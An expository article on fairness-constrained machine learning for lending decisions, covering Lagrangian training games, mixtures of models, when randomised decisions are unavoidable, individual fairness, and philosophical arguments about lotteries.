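In the three-model run, the last model is Model 1, which has a gap of 10 points. The average is nearly fair because each score is η times the sum of all violations so far. After T rounds, the average violation is therefore exactly θₖ/(ηT), which shrinks towards zero as T grows if the score stays bounded. In the example, the score after 100 rounds is 0.2, so the average gap is 0.002, or 0.2 of a point. The violation in any single round need not shrink in this way.

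*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) gives a geometric example of the same problem as in the three-model case. The learner can choose any point in a rectangle, and whatever the penalty for violating the constraints, its best choice is one of the four corners. But the permitted region is a triangle that contains none of them. No single choice is an equilibrium, so an algorithm that looks for one may never converge.

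The same thing happens in real training runs. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, trained a model on the COMPAS data so that its predictions would barely change if someone's recorded race or gender changed. After accuracy had settled, the model still violated all but one of the constraints in 30% to 45% of iterations, and at least one in 85%. A developer who stopped at an arbitrary point would probably have had an unfair model.

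In convex problems, the developer can average the models' internal settings to get one model that does at least as well as the mixture. This fails for yes-or-no decisions and for most neural networks, where the averaged model may behave quite differently from the originals. The reductions method therefore averages the models' decisions instead, by drawing a model at random. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to predictions with more than two categories and to several fairness definitions at once. The guarantee still applies to the averaged mixture, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

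### Constraints without useful gradients

The reductions method assumes a training program that can find a nearly optimal model for any given penalty weights on the fairness constraints. Neural networks usually learn by following gradients, but the gradient of an approval rate is zero almost everywhere. The common remedy is to replace the true violation with a surrogate, a smooth function that is always at least as large. If the surrogate is used both to train the model and to set the weights, however, the weights enforce the surrogate constraint, which can be much stricter than the real one.

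Cotter and colleagues observe that only the learner needs gradients. The price-setter just has to measure the violation, which it can do by counting approvals. They therefore give the players different objectives, which they call proxy-Lagrangians:

Learner minimises: λ₁ × error + Σᵢ λᵢ₊₁ × surrogate violation i

Price-setter maximises: Σᵢ λᵢ₊₁ × actual violation i

The weights add up to one, and λ₁ is the weight on accuracy. When a model violates the actual constraints, the player that sets the weights moves weight from accuracy to the surrogates.

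The game is no longer zero-sum, which makes an ordinary equilibrium very hard to compute, but a weaker one is enough. The learner must do nearly as well as if it had used the best single model in every round. The player that sets the weights must meet a stricter condition. It must not have been able to do much better by consistently replacing one choice with another, such as raising one weight whenever it had raised a different one. The final mixture draws each round's model with probability proportional to λ₁ in that round, so it is less likely to draw models from rounds that put heavy weight on fairness.

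On average, the mixture then nearly satisfies the actual constraints. Its error is close to that of the best model that satisfies the stricter surrogates. The accuracy guarantee is therefore no better than with surrogates for both players, although the mixture has more room to do better in practice. The proof also assumes that the learner's training step works well, which ordinary gradient training of a neural network does not guarantee.

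### How many models the mixture needs

Training for 100 rounds can leave the lender with 100 models to store and check. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough when there are m constraints.

Solving a linear program gives the probabilities for mixing the models from the training run that minimise error while satisfying the m fairness constraints. At least one best solution lies at a corner of the feasible region. With 100 models, there are 100 unknown probabilities, so at least 100 of the program's conditions must hold with equality at a corner. One of these is that the probabilities add up to one, and at most m are fairness constraints. The remaining conditions, at least 99 − m of them, each set a probability to zero, so the mixture uses at most m + 1 models.

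Constraints met with room to spare don't count, so the mixture may need fewer models. On the training data, the new mixture is at least as good as the original, because the original was among the options. The three-model case has one equation to satisfy and needs two models.

Cotter and colleagues tested both ideas on the Adult data. They required the true positive rate for each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table shows the results on test data for the two groups that fell short without constraints.

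| Method | Models | Error rate | Women: % of overall rate | Black people: % of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogates for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| The same, after shrinking | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| The same, after shrinking | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Using surrogates for both players overshot the target and reduced accuracy. The proxy method came within a point of the target with no loss of accuracy, and a mixture of three models did slightly better than a mixture of 100. In another experiment, on images of handwritten digits, the linear program put all the probability on one model, so the result was deterministic.

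### Many overlapping groups

A classifier can treat each listed group equally and still treat combinations of groups very differently. Suppose a lender approves every woman in group A and every man in group B, and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations of group and sex are the same size, both groups and both sexes have an approval rate of 50%, but each combination has a rate of either 100% or 0%. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) studies how to find and prevent such patterns across very large collections of subgroups.

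Their method is also a game, in which an auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation and the learner responds to it. They prove that auditing is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the standard problem of finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance whenever one exists. This problem is hard in the worst case, though *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that ordinary machine-learning heuristics make it manageable. The game converges to the best distribution over classifiers that is fair to the subgroups, which is again a mixture. With thousands of subgroups, the m + 1 result alone could allow thousands of models, unless only a few of the constraints matter.

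### Getting by with one model

The proofs rely on a mixture, but a single model from the same run may work just as well. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compared mixtures with the last and best single models from each run on seven datasets. On COMPAS, the last model from the run that used surrogates for both players violated the constraints by 12.8 points in training, more than the 11.5 points for a model trained without constraints. The shrunken proxy mixture had almost no violation in training and a violation of 1.1 points on test data, with an error rate of 31.7%. The best single model from a simpler variant of the proxy method satisfied the constraints on test data and had an error rate of 31.0%.

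A mixture can also fail on new data. On Adult, the shrunken proxy mixture cut the violation in training from 8.0 points to 1.8, but the violation on test data was 5.6 points, the same as without constraints. The training data included only 345 Black people with high incomes, so it provided little evidence about the rate that was supposed to be equalised.

More recent theory gives conditions under which a single model can have its own guarantee. Elenter and colleagues show that if a model is flexible enough to approximate almost any function, training it with the best weights on the constraints nearly satisfies them without any averaging. Their result requires losses that are convex in the model's output, such as those that measure how far predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. It can therefore support constraints on scores, but it doesn't directly cover the approval rates that result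 from turning scores into yes-or-no decisions. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) extends related theory to exact equalities such as demographic parity, under stronger assumptions.

*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) uses the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. In the three-model case, with a linear penalty of 0.1 per point and a quadratic penalty of 0.12 per squared point, Models 1 and 2 each total 19 + 12 = 31, so Model 3 has the lowest total at 30. The method finds the fair model, but the lender's error rate returns to 30%, because the guarantee is relative to the best single model, not the best mixture.

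The proof also requires smooth losses and constraints. In a test on COMPAS, the last model from this method was slightly more accurate and satisfied the constraints better than the last model from the ordinary Lagrangian. A random draw among the ordinary method's models did about as well, but Boero and colleagues consider it impractical to store and run so many models.

Another approach, used in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, adds a small reward for randomness to the objective, which makes the best response to each set of fairness-constraint weights unique. The solution is a single formula rather than a mixture of models, but it still involves chance because it gives each person a probability for each answer.

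Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that there is still no widely accepted way to train deep networks under constraints.

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, explain why some problems need a mixture of models and others don't. The penalty weights on the constraints determine only an average of the constraint violations, and there may be no single model with that average. In the three-model case, a graph of the lowest penalised loss against the penalty weight rises with slope 10 until the weight reaches 0.1, then falls with slope −10. These slopes are the gaps of Models 1 and 2, so neither model has a gap of zero, but an equal mixture of them does. If the graph had a smooth top instead of a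 corner, its slope there would be zero, and under some further assumptions a single deterministic model would be enough.

Even with a corner, the lender can avoid the lottery by splicing the two models together, if the class of models is rich enough. The lender would use some detail in the files to divide applicants into two halves with the same make-up, then apply Model 1 to one half and Model 2 to the other. The combined rule would be deterministic, with no gap and an error rate of 19%. This works only if the files differ enough for the lender to divide applicants as finely as it needs to.

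## When chance is unavoidable and what it buys

A lender that cares only about accuracy never needs a coin. Take an applicant who would repay with probability η, given everything in the file, and suppose the lender approves with probability f. The chance of a mistake is:

f × (1 − η) + (1 − f) × η = η + f × (1 − 2η)

This is a straight line in f, so its lowest value is at one end. The lender should approve for certain if η is above 1/2 and refuse for certain if it is below. At exactly 1/2, every f gives the same error. Agarwal and Deshpande note that this deterministic threshold is the best of all rules, including randomised ones, and that weighting the two kinds of error differently only moves the threshold.

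Under a fairness constraint, the lender can no longer decide each case separately, because approving more people in one group requires it to approve more in the other.

### A case where only a coin works

Agarwal and Deshpande give a small example with an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. Scaled up to 800 applicants, it looks like this:

| Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
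| Group A, all with the same file | 300 | 100 |
| Group D, first type of file | 100 | 100 |
| Group D, second type of file | 0 | 200 |

Since everyone in group A has the same file, a deterministic rule must approve all 400 or none of them. Demographic parity then requires the same decision for everyone in group D. Approving everyone is wrong for the 400 who would default, and refusing everyone is wrong for the 400 who would repay, so the error rate is 1/2 either way.

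By flipping a coin, the lender can approve each person in group A with probability 1/2. In group D, it can approve everyone with the first type of file and nobody with the second. Each group then has an expected approval rate of 50%. On average, the lender makes 200 mistakes in group A and 100 in group D, an overall error rate of 3/8.

A lender with no constraint would get 1/4 of its decisions wrong. Demographic parity therefore adds 1/4 to the error rate under a deterministic rule, but only 1/8 if the lender can decide by coin flip. To get the smaller increase, the lender has to put everyone in group A into the lottery, and on average 150 of the group's 300 good borrowers will be refused a loan.

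### The form of the best rule

Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best rule under demographic parity always has the same form as the one in the example. The lender ranks each group by score and approves the same top share r of each. If the cutoff falls among people with the same score, the lender draws lots among them for the remaining places, so chance decides at most one score in each group.

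The proof fixes r and compares this rule with any other that has the same approval rate. The other rule must give some people a chance of a loan while people in the same group with higher scores might still be refused. Shifting some of that chance to the higher-scoring people leaves the approval rate unchanged and reduces the expected number of mistakes.

The lender still has to choose r. The graph of the error rate against r is made of straight segments and bends only upwards, so its lowest point is at a bend or an end. At each bend, the cutoff for at least one group falls exactly between two scores. With two groups, there is therefore always a best rule that needs a coin toss in at most one of them.

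In the lending example with three score bands, the best shared approval rate, r, is 60%. The lender applies the looser cut-off to group B without randomising. In group A, it approves everyone in the high band and a random 140 of the 240 people in the middle band, who each have a 58% chance. The overall error rate is 26%, the same as with no constraint, because half of group A's middle band would repay, so the number of them approved doesn't affect accuracy. The only deterministic rules that satisfy demographic parity exactly are to approve everyone, with an error rate of 45%, or to refuse everyone, with 55%, so randomising improves accuracy by 19 percentage points over the better of the two.

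Agarwal and Deshpande prove a similar result for equal false positive rates, except that the approved share can differ between groups. The same technique also works for equal opportunity.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, reach the same kind of rule through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. With a price t on the gap between groups, the lender approves an applicant if:

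2η − 1 > t × w

The left side is the expected gain in accuracy from approving instead of refusing. The weight w is how much an approval adds to the gap. For demographic parity, w is 1/p for one group and −1/p for the other, where p is the group's share of all applicants. Each group therefore gets a fixed threshold, above 1/2 for one and below 1/2 for the other. For equal opportunity, w is also proportional to η, because only people who would repay count towards the gap. The inequality still reduces to one threshold per group.

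In the example with 800 applicants, t = 1/4 gives a threshold of 3/4 for group A and 1/4 for group D. In group D, applicants of the first type score 1/2 and get loans, while those of the second type score 0 and don't. Everyone in group A scores exactly 3/4, the group's threshold, so the formula doesn't determine which of them get loans.

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extend the threshold rule to combinations such as race and gender, with a separate fairness penalty for each combined group. The rule again randomises only for people exactly on the threshold. Yang and colleagues call the probability used there arbitrary. Every probability does give the same total of errors and fairness penalties, but the fairness constraint may allow only one. In the example, any probability other than 1/2 for group A violates demographic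 parity.

### Point masses

Group A is an extreme case of a point mass, a set of people with identical files or identical scores who make up a noticeable share of the population. A continuous score has no point masses, so moving the threshold changes the approval rate smoothly, and some threshold gives exactly the rate the lender wants. The lender would still have to toss a coin for anyone exactly on the threshold, but the probability that an applicant has that score is zero.

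Zeng and colleagues' best rule is deterministic because their main theorem assumes continuity. Without this assumption, they find that the best rule has to randomise on the threshold. More recent work often relies on the same assumption. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), for example, uses a single number t to set the thresholds for all groups, provided that the scores have a density. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) also builds on the deterministic threshold formula.

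Scores in a real data set are never continuous, so the size of the largest tie matters. If no score accounts for more than a share s of a group, the approval rates that cut-offs can reach are at most s apart, and one of them lies within s/2 of any target. If all 1,000 applicants in a group have different scores, the lender can get within 0.05 of a percentage point of its target without randomising. In the three-band example, group A's middle band is 24% of the group, so the lender could miss by as much as 12 points. It actually misses by 10, because its target is 60% and the nearest cut-off gives 70%. The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity, with s as a share of the people in the group who would repay.

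*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) uses this fact to limit the effect of removing randomisation. Its deterministic rule and the best randomised rule disagree, on the data used to fit them, only about people for whom the randomised rule needs a random draw. The deterministic rule may break the fairness constraint on those data, but not by much if there are few such people.

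A lender can have detailed files on its applicants and still get coarse scores. A decision tree with 20 end points produces at most 20 different scores, however much data it uses. The lender may be able to shrink the lottery by using a model that produces finer scores.

### Why equalised odds is different

Even with a continuous score, equalised odds may require randomisation, because the best point the groups can share may lie below one group's ROC curve, as Hardt and colleagues show geometrically.

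In the lending example, decisions for group A have to become less accurate to reach the point set by group B's looser cut-off. The lender now needs two prices, one for each gap. At the prices that make this point optimal, the value of a loan compared with a refusal is as follows:

| Loan to | Accuracy | Fairness charge or refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Group A, would default | −1 | +1 | 0 |
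| Group B, would repay | +1 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Group B, would default | −1 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

For group B, a loan is worthwhile if the chance of repayment is above 45%, as it is in the high and middle bands. A loan to anyone in group A is worth exactly zero. Under demographic parity, a tie at the threshold involves only people with one score, but here it involves everyone in group A, so a finer score can't make the tie smaller.

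All rules that give group A the required pair of rates are equally accurate, so the lender can choose among them. Hardt and colleagues' random threshold is one option. If the score is continuous, a deterministic rule can also achieve those rates by dividing part of the score range into thin slices and approving applicants in only some of them. Such a rule might approve an applicant who scores 601 and refuse one who scores 605. Equalised odds therefore doesn't strictly require chance when scores are continuous, but the lender may have to choose between a deterministic rule and one in which a higher score never hurts.

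### Removing the coin in theory

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1951 that this kind of replacement is possible in general. Suppose a randomised rule chooses among a finite number of answers and is applied to cases drawn from any of a finite number of distributions, none of which has a point mass. Then some deterministic rule gives each answer with the same overall probability as the randomised rule under each distribution.

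Equalised odds between two groups involves four distributions of files, one for the people who would repay and one for the people who would default in each group. If no single file has positive probability in any of these distributions, some deterministic rule has the same true and false positive rates as the lender's lottery. Its error rate is also the same, because the error rate is a weighted sum of those rates. The theorem doesn't apply to the example with 800 applicants, because everyone in group A has the same file.

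Modern training theory uses a similar assumption. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) gives a guarantee for fair training that requires either convex losses or a distribution of files with no point masses within each outcome. Knowing that a good deterministic rule exists doesn't give the developer a way to find it, and the guarantee still applies to a model that the developer draws at random from the training run.

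The theorem also allows the rule to use any detail in the file. Instead of running a 44% lottery among people with the same score, a lender whose files include account numbers could approve everyone whose number ends in 00 to 43. This leaves the expected rates unchanged as long as those digits are unrelated to repayment or group. The same file always gets the same answer, but rejected applicants have no better reason for their refusal than they would under the lottery.

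This is unavoidable if the score is the best possible one. Everyone in the tie then has the same chance of repaying given everything in the file, so no detail that separates them can help predict repayment further. If some detail does predict repayment, the lender should add it to the score, which would break up the tie for a good reason. An arbitrary detail such as month of birth or street number can even be worse than a coin toss because, unlike a coin toss, it might be related to religion or disability.

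### When deterministic rules can equalise the odds

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, ask when a deterministic rule can satisfy equalised odds, even with unlimited data. For rules that give both answers, they find two conditions that are necessary and together sufficient:

- Some people in every group get a yes, and some people in every group get a no.
- The files that lead to a yes account for the same share of people who would repay in every group, and for the same share of people who would default.

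The latter condition restates equalised odds as a sum over files. This form is useful because it shows how much has to coincide when there are only a few kinds of file.

Tang and Zhang illustrate this with a single yes-or-no clue, which could be whether an applicant has a savings account. The table shows the percentage of people who have one.

| | Case 1: group 0 | Case 1: group 1 | Case 2: group 0 | Case 2: group 1 |
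|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Would default | 30% | 70% | 40% | 70% |

In the first case, the lender can approve people in group 0 who have an account and people in group 1 who don't. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. This works only because the percentages mirror each other. In the second case they don't, so the only deterministic rules that equalise the odds are to approve everyone or refuse everyone.

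Randomisation solves the second case. In group 0, the lender approves everyone with an account and nobody else, which gives rates of 60% and 40%. In group 1, it approves a random 68% of people without an account and a random 28% of people with one, which gives the same rates.

Tang and Zhang prove that a randomised correction can always equalise the odds without ignoring the original predictions, as long as those predictions are informative within every group. Even the most accurate unconstrained rule can fail this condition. With the group sizes they use for the second case, that rule approves all of group 0 and refuses all of group 1. As in the case that Woodworth and colleagues constructed, correcting such answers can't do better than guessing, so the lender has to go back to the clue itself.

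Tang and Zhang also simulated the second case, with 500 people and ten repetitions. The gap is the difference in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 71% | 100 points |
| Deterministic fair method | 55% | 34 points |
| Randomised fair method (reductions) | 54% | 3 points |

They present this as evidence for using chance, since the randomised method has a much smaller gap at almost the same accuracy. But neither algorithm in the simulation gets close to the best rule of its kind. A deterministic rule that approves people with an account in group 0 and people without one in group 1 would have an accuracy of 65% and a gap of 20 points. Logistic regression, the type of model in the simulation, can't express this rule unless the developer adds a term that combines group and clue. The randomised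 rule described above removes the remaining 20-point gap but lowers accuracy from 65% to 60%.

The benefit of randomness also depends on how the model uses it. In another experiment, Tang and Zhang predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, with the share of African-American residents as the protected feature. Giving a neural network random noise as an extra input made it more likely to pass a statistical test of equalised odds, but doing the same with a linear model brought no clear improvement. They explain that adding independent noise to an unfair linear prediction can't make it fair.

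### More answers and other constraints

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* extends the threshold rule to decisions with more than two possible answers, such as a full loan, a smaller loan or a refusal, and doesn't assume continuous scores. Each answer gets a value that combines its probability of being correct with a fairness adjustment. The lender picks the answer with the highest value and needs to choose at random only if answers tie for the highest. The adjustment can use the probability that an applicant belongs to each group, so the lender doesn't have to know the applicant's group when it decides.

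A similar pattern holds for sufficiency, which requires that people who receive the same decision have the same rate of repayment in every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies scores with a limited number of values, for which the best rule may draw lots among people at one score value and is deterministic for everyone else. On a graph of the results a lender can achieve, deterministic thresholds give the points where pieces of the boundary meet, and the lender must randomise to reach the boundary points between them.

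### Allowing a small gap

A tolerance can replace randomisation under demographic parity too. In the three-band example, both groups can use their looser cut-offs if the lender tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points. The lender then approves 70% of group A and 60% of group B, and the error rate is still 26%. This also satisfies the four-fifths rule, since 60% is about 86% of 70%.

Zeng and colleagues give a general argument for tolerating some gap. They prove that the lowest possible error rate is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further reduction of the same size raises that error rate by at least as much as the previous one. This result concerns the best rules of any kind, including randomised ones. Deterministic rules can behave very differently when there are large point masses, as the example with 800 applicants shows.

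| Permitted gap in approval rates | Lowest error rate with a coin | Lowest error rate without a coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 50% |
| 10 points | 35% | 50% |
| 30 points | 30% | 50% |
| 50 points | 25% | 25% |

A small tolerance doesn't help a deterministic rule here, because group A's approval rate can only be 0% or 100%. The lender has to accept a gap of 50 points before it can do better than approving or refusing everyone.

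Even when a tolerance allows a good deterministic rule, the most accurate rule may involve chance. With a permitted gap of 10 points, the best rule for the 800 applicants approves 60% of group A by lot, because this uses the full allowance. If few applicants are tied at any one score, the lender gives up very little by replacing such a lottery with the same decision for everyone in it.

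## What fairness on average leaves to the individual

Expected parity is a fact about groups and averages, but each applicant gets a single answer. The usual objection to settling that answer by lottery has three steps:

1. A lender should treat like cases alike.
2. A randomised rule gives like cases different outcomes.
3. It therefore wrongs someone, presumably the applicant who loses the draw.

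The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry links the argument's opening step to a Roman legal definition of justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". On this view, justice is the opposite of arbitrariness, and a decision-maker achieves it by following a rule about what is due to anyone with certain features. A randomised classifier is such a rule if an applicant is due a chance of a loan, but not if the applicant is due the loan itself. The argument therefore depends on what treating people alike means.

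### Three test cases

The lottery for demographic parity gives everyone in group B's middle band a 44% chance, so two applicants there with identical files get different answers with probability 2 × 0.44 × 0.56, or about 49%. The main reply to the objection is that equal chances are equal treatment, since no one with the same file as the loser had better odds. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, traces the fairness of lotteries to this idea and argues that the equal chance represents each person's equal claim to the good.

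Insisting on equal outcomes can also have unattractive results. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that when people have equal claims to something that can't go to all of them, giving it to nobody would treat them equally. The lender could likewise refuse all 250 people in the band. But it could also approve them all, whereas a single kidney can go to only one person. The lender uses a lottery because of the parity constraint, not because loans are scarce.

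Now suppose the lender assesses one applicant twice, with the same odds of approval each time. The two decisions will differ 49% of the time. If the lender would have approved the same file an hour earlier, nothing in the file explains why the applicant was rejected rather than approved. Pointing out that the odds were equal doesn't address the applicant's complaint that the lender was inconsistent.

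The reply fails completely when a better applicant loses to a worse one. Under the lottery for equalised odds, applicants in group A's middle and low bands have the same one-in-three chance, although those in the middle band are much more likely to repay. Given one applicant from each band, there is a 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%, chance that the better one loses and the worse one wins, and the reverse is equally likely. These cases aren't alike, so equal chances can't be defended as treating like cases alike. Demographic parity avoids this problem within a group because its best rule draws lots only among people with the same score.

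In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) collect several objections of this sort. Randomising wastes information the decision-maker already has. It also exposes people to error because they were unlucky, not because their cases were especially uncertain. The final objection is that no group would prefer the randomised rule. In the earlier correction of yes-or-no predictions, for example, group 1's decisions stay the same while group 0's become less accurate.

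The claim about preferences assumes that each group wants accuracy, but individual members may want something else. Of the 550 people in group 0 whom the model would have turned down, about 79 get a loan through the draw, although 64 of them would default. Those who lose by the correction have a complaint, but not everyone in their group shares it.

### A definition that compares odds

The best-known formal version of "treat like cases alike" is compatible with lotteries. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the task at hand. They expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they want it to be public. A rule M gives each person a probability distribution over the possible answers. It is individually fair if, for every pair of people:

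D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D measures the distance between the two distributions. One option is half the sum of the differences in the probability of each answer. For yes-or-no decisions, as *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) notes, this is just the difference between the two people's chances of a yes, averaged over the random draw:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Two people with identical relevant features are at distance zero, so they must have the same odds, but they needn't have the same outcome. The condition limits how differently the lender may treat applicants, but never requires it to give a better applicant better odds. All three test cases can therefore satisfy the condition, and giving everyone the same odds always does. Dwork and colleagues rely on the lender's interests to separate good applicants from bad ones. The lender solves a linear program to find the rule with the lowest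 expected loss among those that meet the condition.

This definition favours randomised rules because a deterministic rule can change its answer only by jumping from 0 to 1. Suppose 101 applicants stand in a line from weakest to strongest, with a distance of 0.01 between neighbours. A deterministic rule must give each pair of neighbours the same answer, so it must approve everyone or refuse everyone. A randomised rule can give the weakest applicant no chance of approval, the next a 1% chance, and so on up to 100% for the strongest.

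Dwork and colleagues also consider a measure based on ratios, the logarithm of the largest factor by which two people's chances of the same answer differ. Chances of 1% and 2% are much further apart on this measure (0.69) than chances of 50% and 51% (0.02), though both pairs differ by one percentage point. A certain yes and a certain no are infinitely far apart, so a deterministic rule can meet their fairness condition under this measure only if it gives the same answer to any two people who are a finite distance apart.

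Treating similar individuals similarly doesn't guarantee parity between groups. Dwork and colleagues show that, when differences in treatment are measured as differences in probability, this condition guarantees near-equal selection rates only if the two groups' distributions are close. They measure closeness by the average distance people would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. If the groups are far apart, a lender that wants parity has to relax individual fairness somewhere.

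### Spreading out the threshold

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* proves a related result for applicants who can improve their scores at a cost, perhaps by paying off a debt. With a fixed threshold t, everyone within a certain distance C below it improves their score enough to get a loan. People further down don't try, because the improvement would cost more than the loan is worth to them, so the effective threshold is t − C.

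Two applicants on either side of this line may have almost identical files and opposite outcomes. The one just above it also makes the most effort that is still worthwhile, while the one just below makes none. However loose the limit on how fast treatment may change with the file, some pair of applicants breaks it. The proof covers any fixed threshold that leaves some people below the line, provided that differences between files affect the score.

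A random threshold can meet the limit if its probability is spread thinly enough. Two applicants' chances of approval differ by the probability that the threshold falls between their scores. If the lender draws the threshold uniformly between 600 and 650, each one-point interval has a 2% probability, so the chances of applicants five points apart differ by at most 10 percentage points. The paper finds the most accurate distribution by dividing the score range into bins and solving a linear program that caps the probability in each bin.

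The smoothness, however, exists only before the lender draws a threshold. The model assumes that applicants respond to the drawn threshold, so they must know it before deciding whether to make the effort, and by then they again face a sharp cutoff.

Spreading the threshold also differs from the usual method for equalised odds, which chooses at random between two cut-offs, so a person's chance of a favourable decision jumps at each one.

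### Curves instead of steps

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examine those jumps in the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, with scores on a different scale. To equalise the odds, the two-cut-off method gives white applicants with scores from 25 up to 50 a 50% chance of a loan. Someone who scores 49.5 has the same chance as someone who scores 25, even though the person with 25 is 6.6 times more likely to default. Someone who scores 24.5 has no chance, though their risk of default is only 1.03 times that of the person with 25.

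The chances an applicant can get also depend on their group. Black applicants with scores from 23.5 up to 85 have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant has at any score. A 50% chance is likewise unavailable to Black applicants. Small and colleagues propose a new condition, equalised individual odds, to rule this out. It requires that any chance available to one group at some score also be available to every other group at some score, though not necessarily the same one. This requirement is weak, since two groups with different fixed cut-offs satisfy it because the only chances in either group are 0 and 1.

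Their solution replaces the flat step with a curve that rises continuously from no chance of a loan at the lower threshold, t₀, to certainty at the upper one, t₁. The simplest version uses two straight lines that meet at the score t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀). The chance of a loan at that score is p, which makes the curve's average height between the thresholds the same as that of a flat step at p. The other versions use quadratic, cubic or fourth-order polynomials. The method then searches for the thresholds and p that equalise the groups' error rates.

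For white applicants, the fitted linear curve runs from 9.5 to 52, with p = 0.348. The chances of a loan change as follows.

| White applicant's score | Two cut-offs | Linear curve |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 0% | 19% |
| 25 | 50% | 19% |
| 49.5 | 50% | 89% |
| 50 | 100% | 91% |

On the credit data, the largest gap in error rates was 0.28 when each group had the single cut-off that maximised its accuracy. Both the steps and the curves reduced it to less than 0.0002. Small and colleagues also tested the method on COMPAS risk scores for four groups defined by race and sex, where a higher score means a greater risk of reoffending. Under the two-cut-off method, white men with scores from 24 up to 41 all had the same 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, although those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom. The curves made the chance vary with the score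 within this range, and the gap in error rates fell from 0.148 to less than 0.0003.

In both datasets, the curves' accuracy stayed within 0.03 percentage points of the two-cut-off method's for every group. This is expected in theory, because all rules that give a group the same true and false positive rates are equally accurate for that group. The curves therefore improve the order in which people get their chances without reducing accuracy.

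A curve that favours higher scores within the band can widen the range of scores the lottery covers, because it lowers the group's accuracy less than equal odds would. For white applicants, the range grows from 25 points to 42.5 with the linear curve and 67.5 with the quadratic one. For Black applicants, the linear curve narrows it from 61.5 points to 22. Small and colleagues leave the search for curves that expose the fewest people to chance for future work.

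The curves are continuous but can be steep. On the linear curve for Black applicants, the chance of a loan rises from zero at a score of 20.5 to 83% at about 24.2, or 22 percentage points for each point of score. Dwork and colleagues' condition sets the maximum rate of change in advance, whereas here the rate depends on the fitting procedure, and Small and colleagues guarantee only that it is finite.

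Hispanic applicants have the lowest ROC curve at the shared point, so they keep a single cut-off at 30 instead of getting a curve of probabilities. Their chance of a loan still jumps from zero to one at that cut-off. Applicants in the other groups can have any chance in between, so equalised individual odds fails between them and Hispanic applicants.

The method also makes no comparison across groups, because Small and colleagues assume that two people from different groups are never similar. At a score of 25, the step method gives a Black applicant a 97% chance and a white applicant 50%. The linear curves give them 84% and 19%, so the difference grows from 47 percentage points to 64. This difference doesn't prove unfairness, because the same score may predict repayment differently in the two groups, but the method provides no way to check whether the difference is unfair.

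### A chance or the thing itself

Some people lose however smooth the odds are, and the equal-chances reply depends on the assumption that they still received something of value. The economist Peter Diamond gave the classic argument for this in 1967. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) presents it with two people who have equal claims to one indivisible good, such as a kidney.

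| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Decide by coin | Person 1 gets the kidney | Person 2 gets the kidney |
| Decide without it | Person 1 gets the kidney | Person 1 gets the kidney |

By assumption, it is equally good for either person to get the kidney. Each column then contains two equally good outcomes, so anyone who judges only outcomes must rank the two policies equally. Diamond judged the coin toss to be better. If he was right, its advantage must come from the chance it gave person 2, because the outcomes are equally good.

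A common response is to count the procedure as part of the outcome, so that getting a kidney by a fair draw is a different outcome from getting one by decree. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. They favour a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake, so a half chance of a kidney can be worth more than half as much as the kidney.

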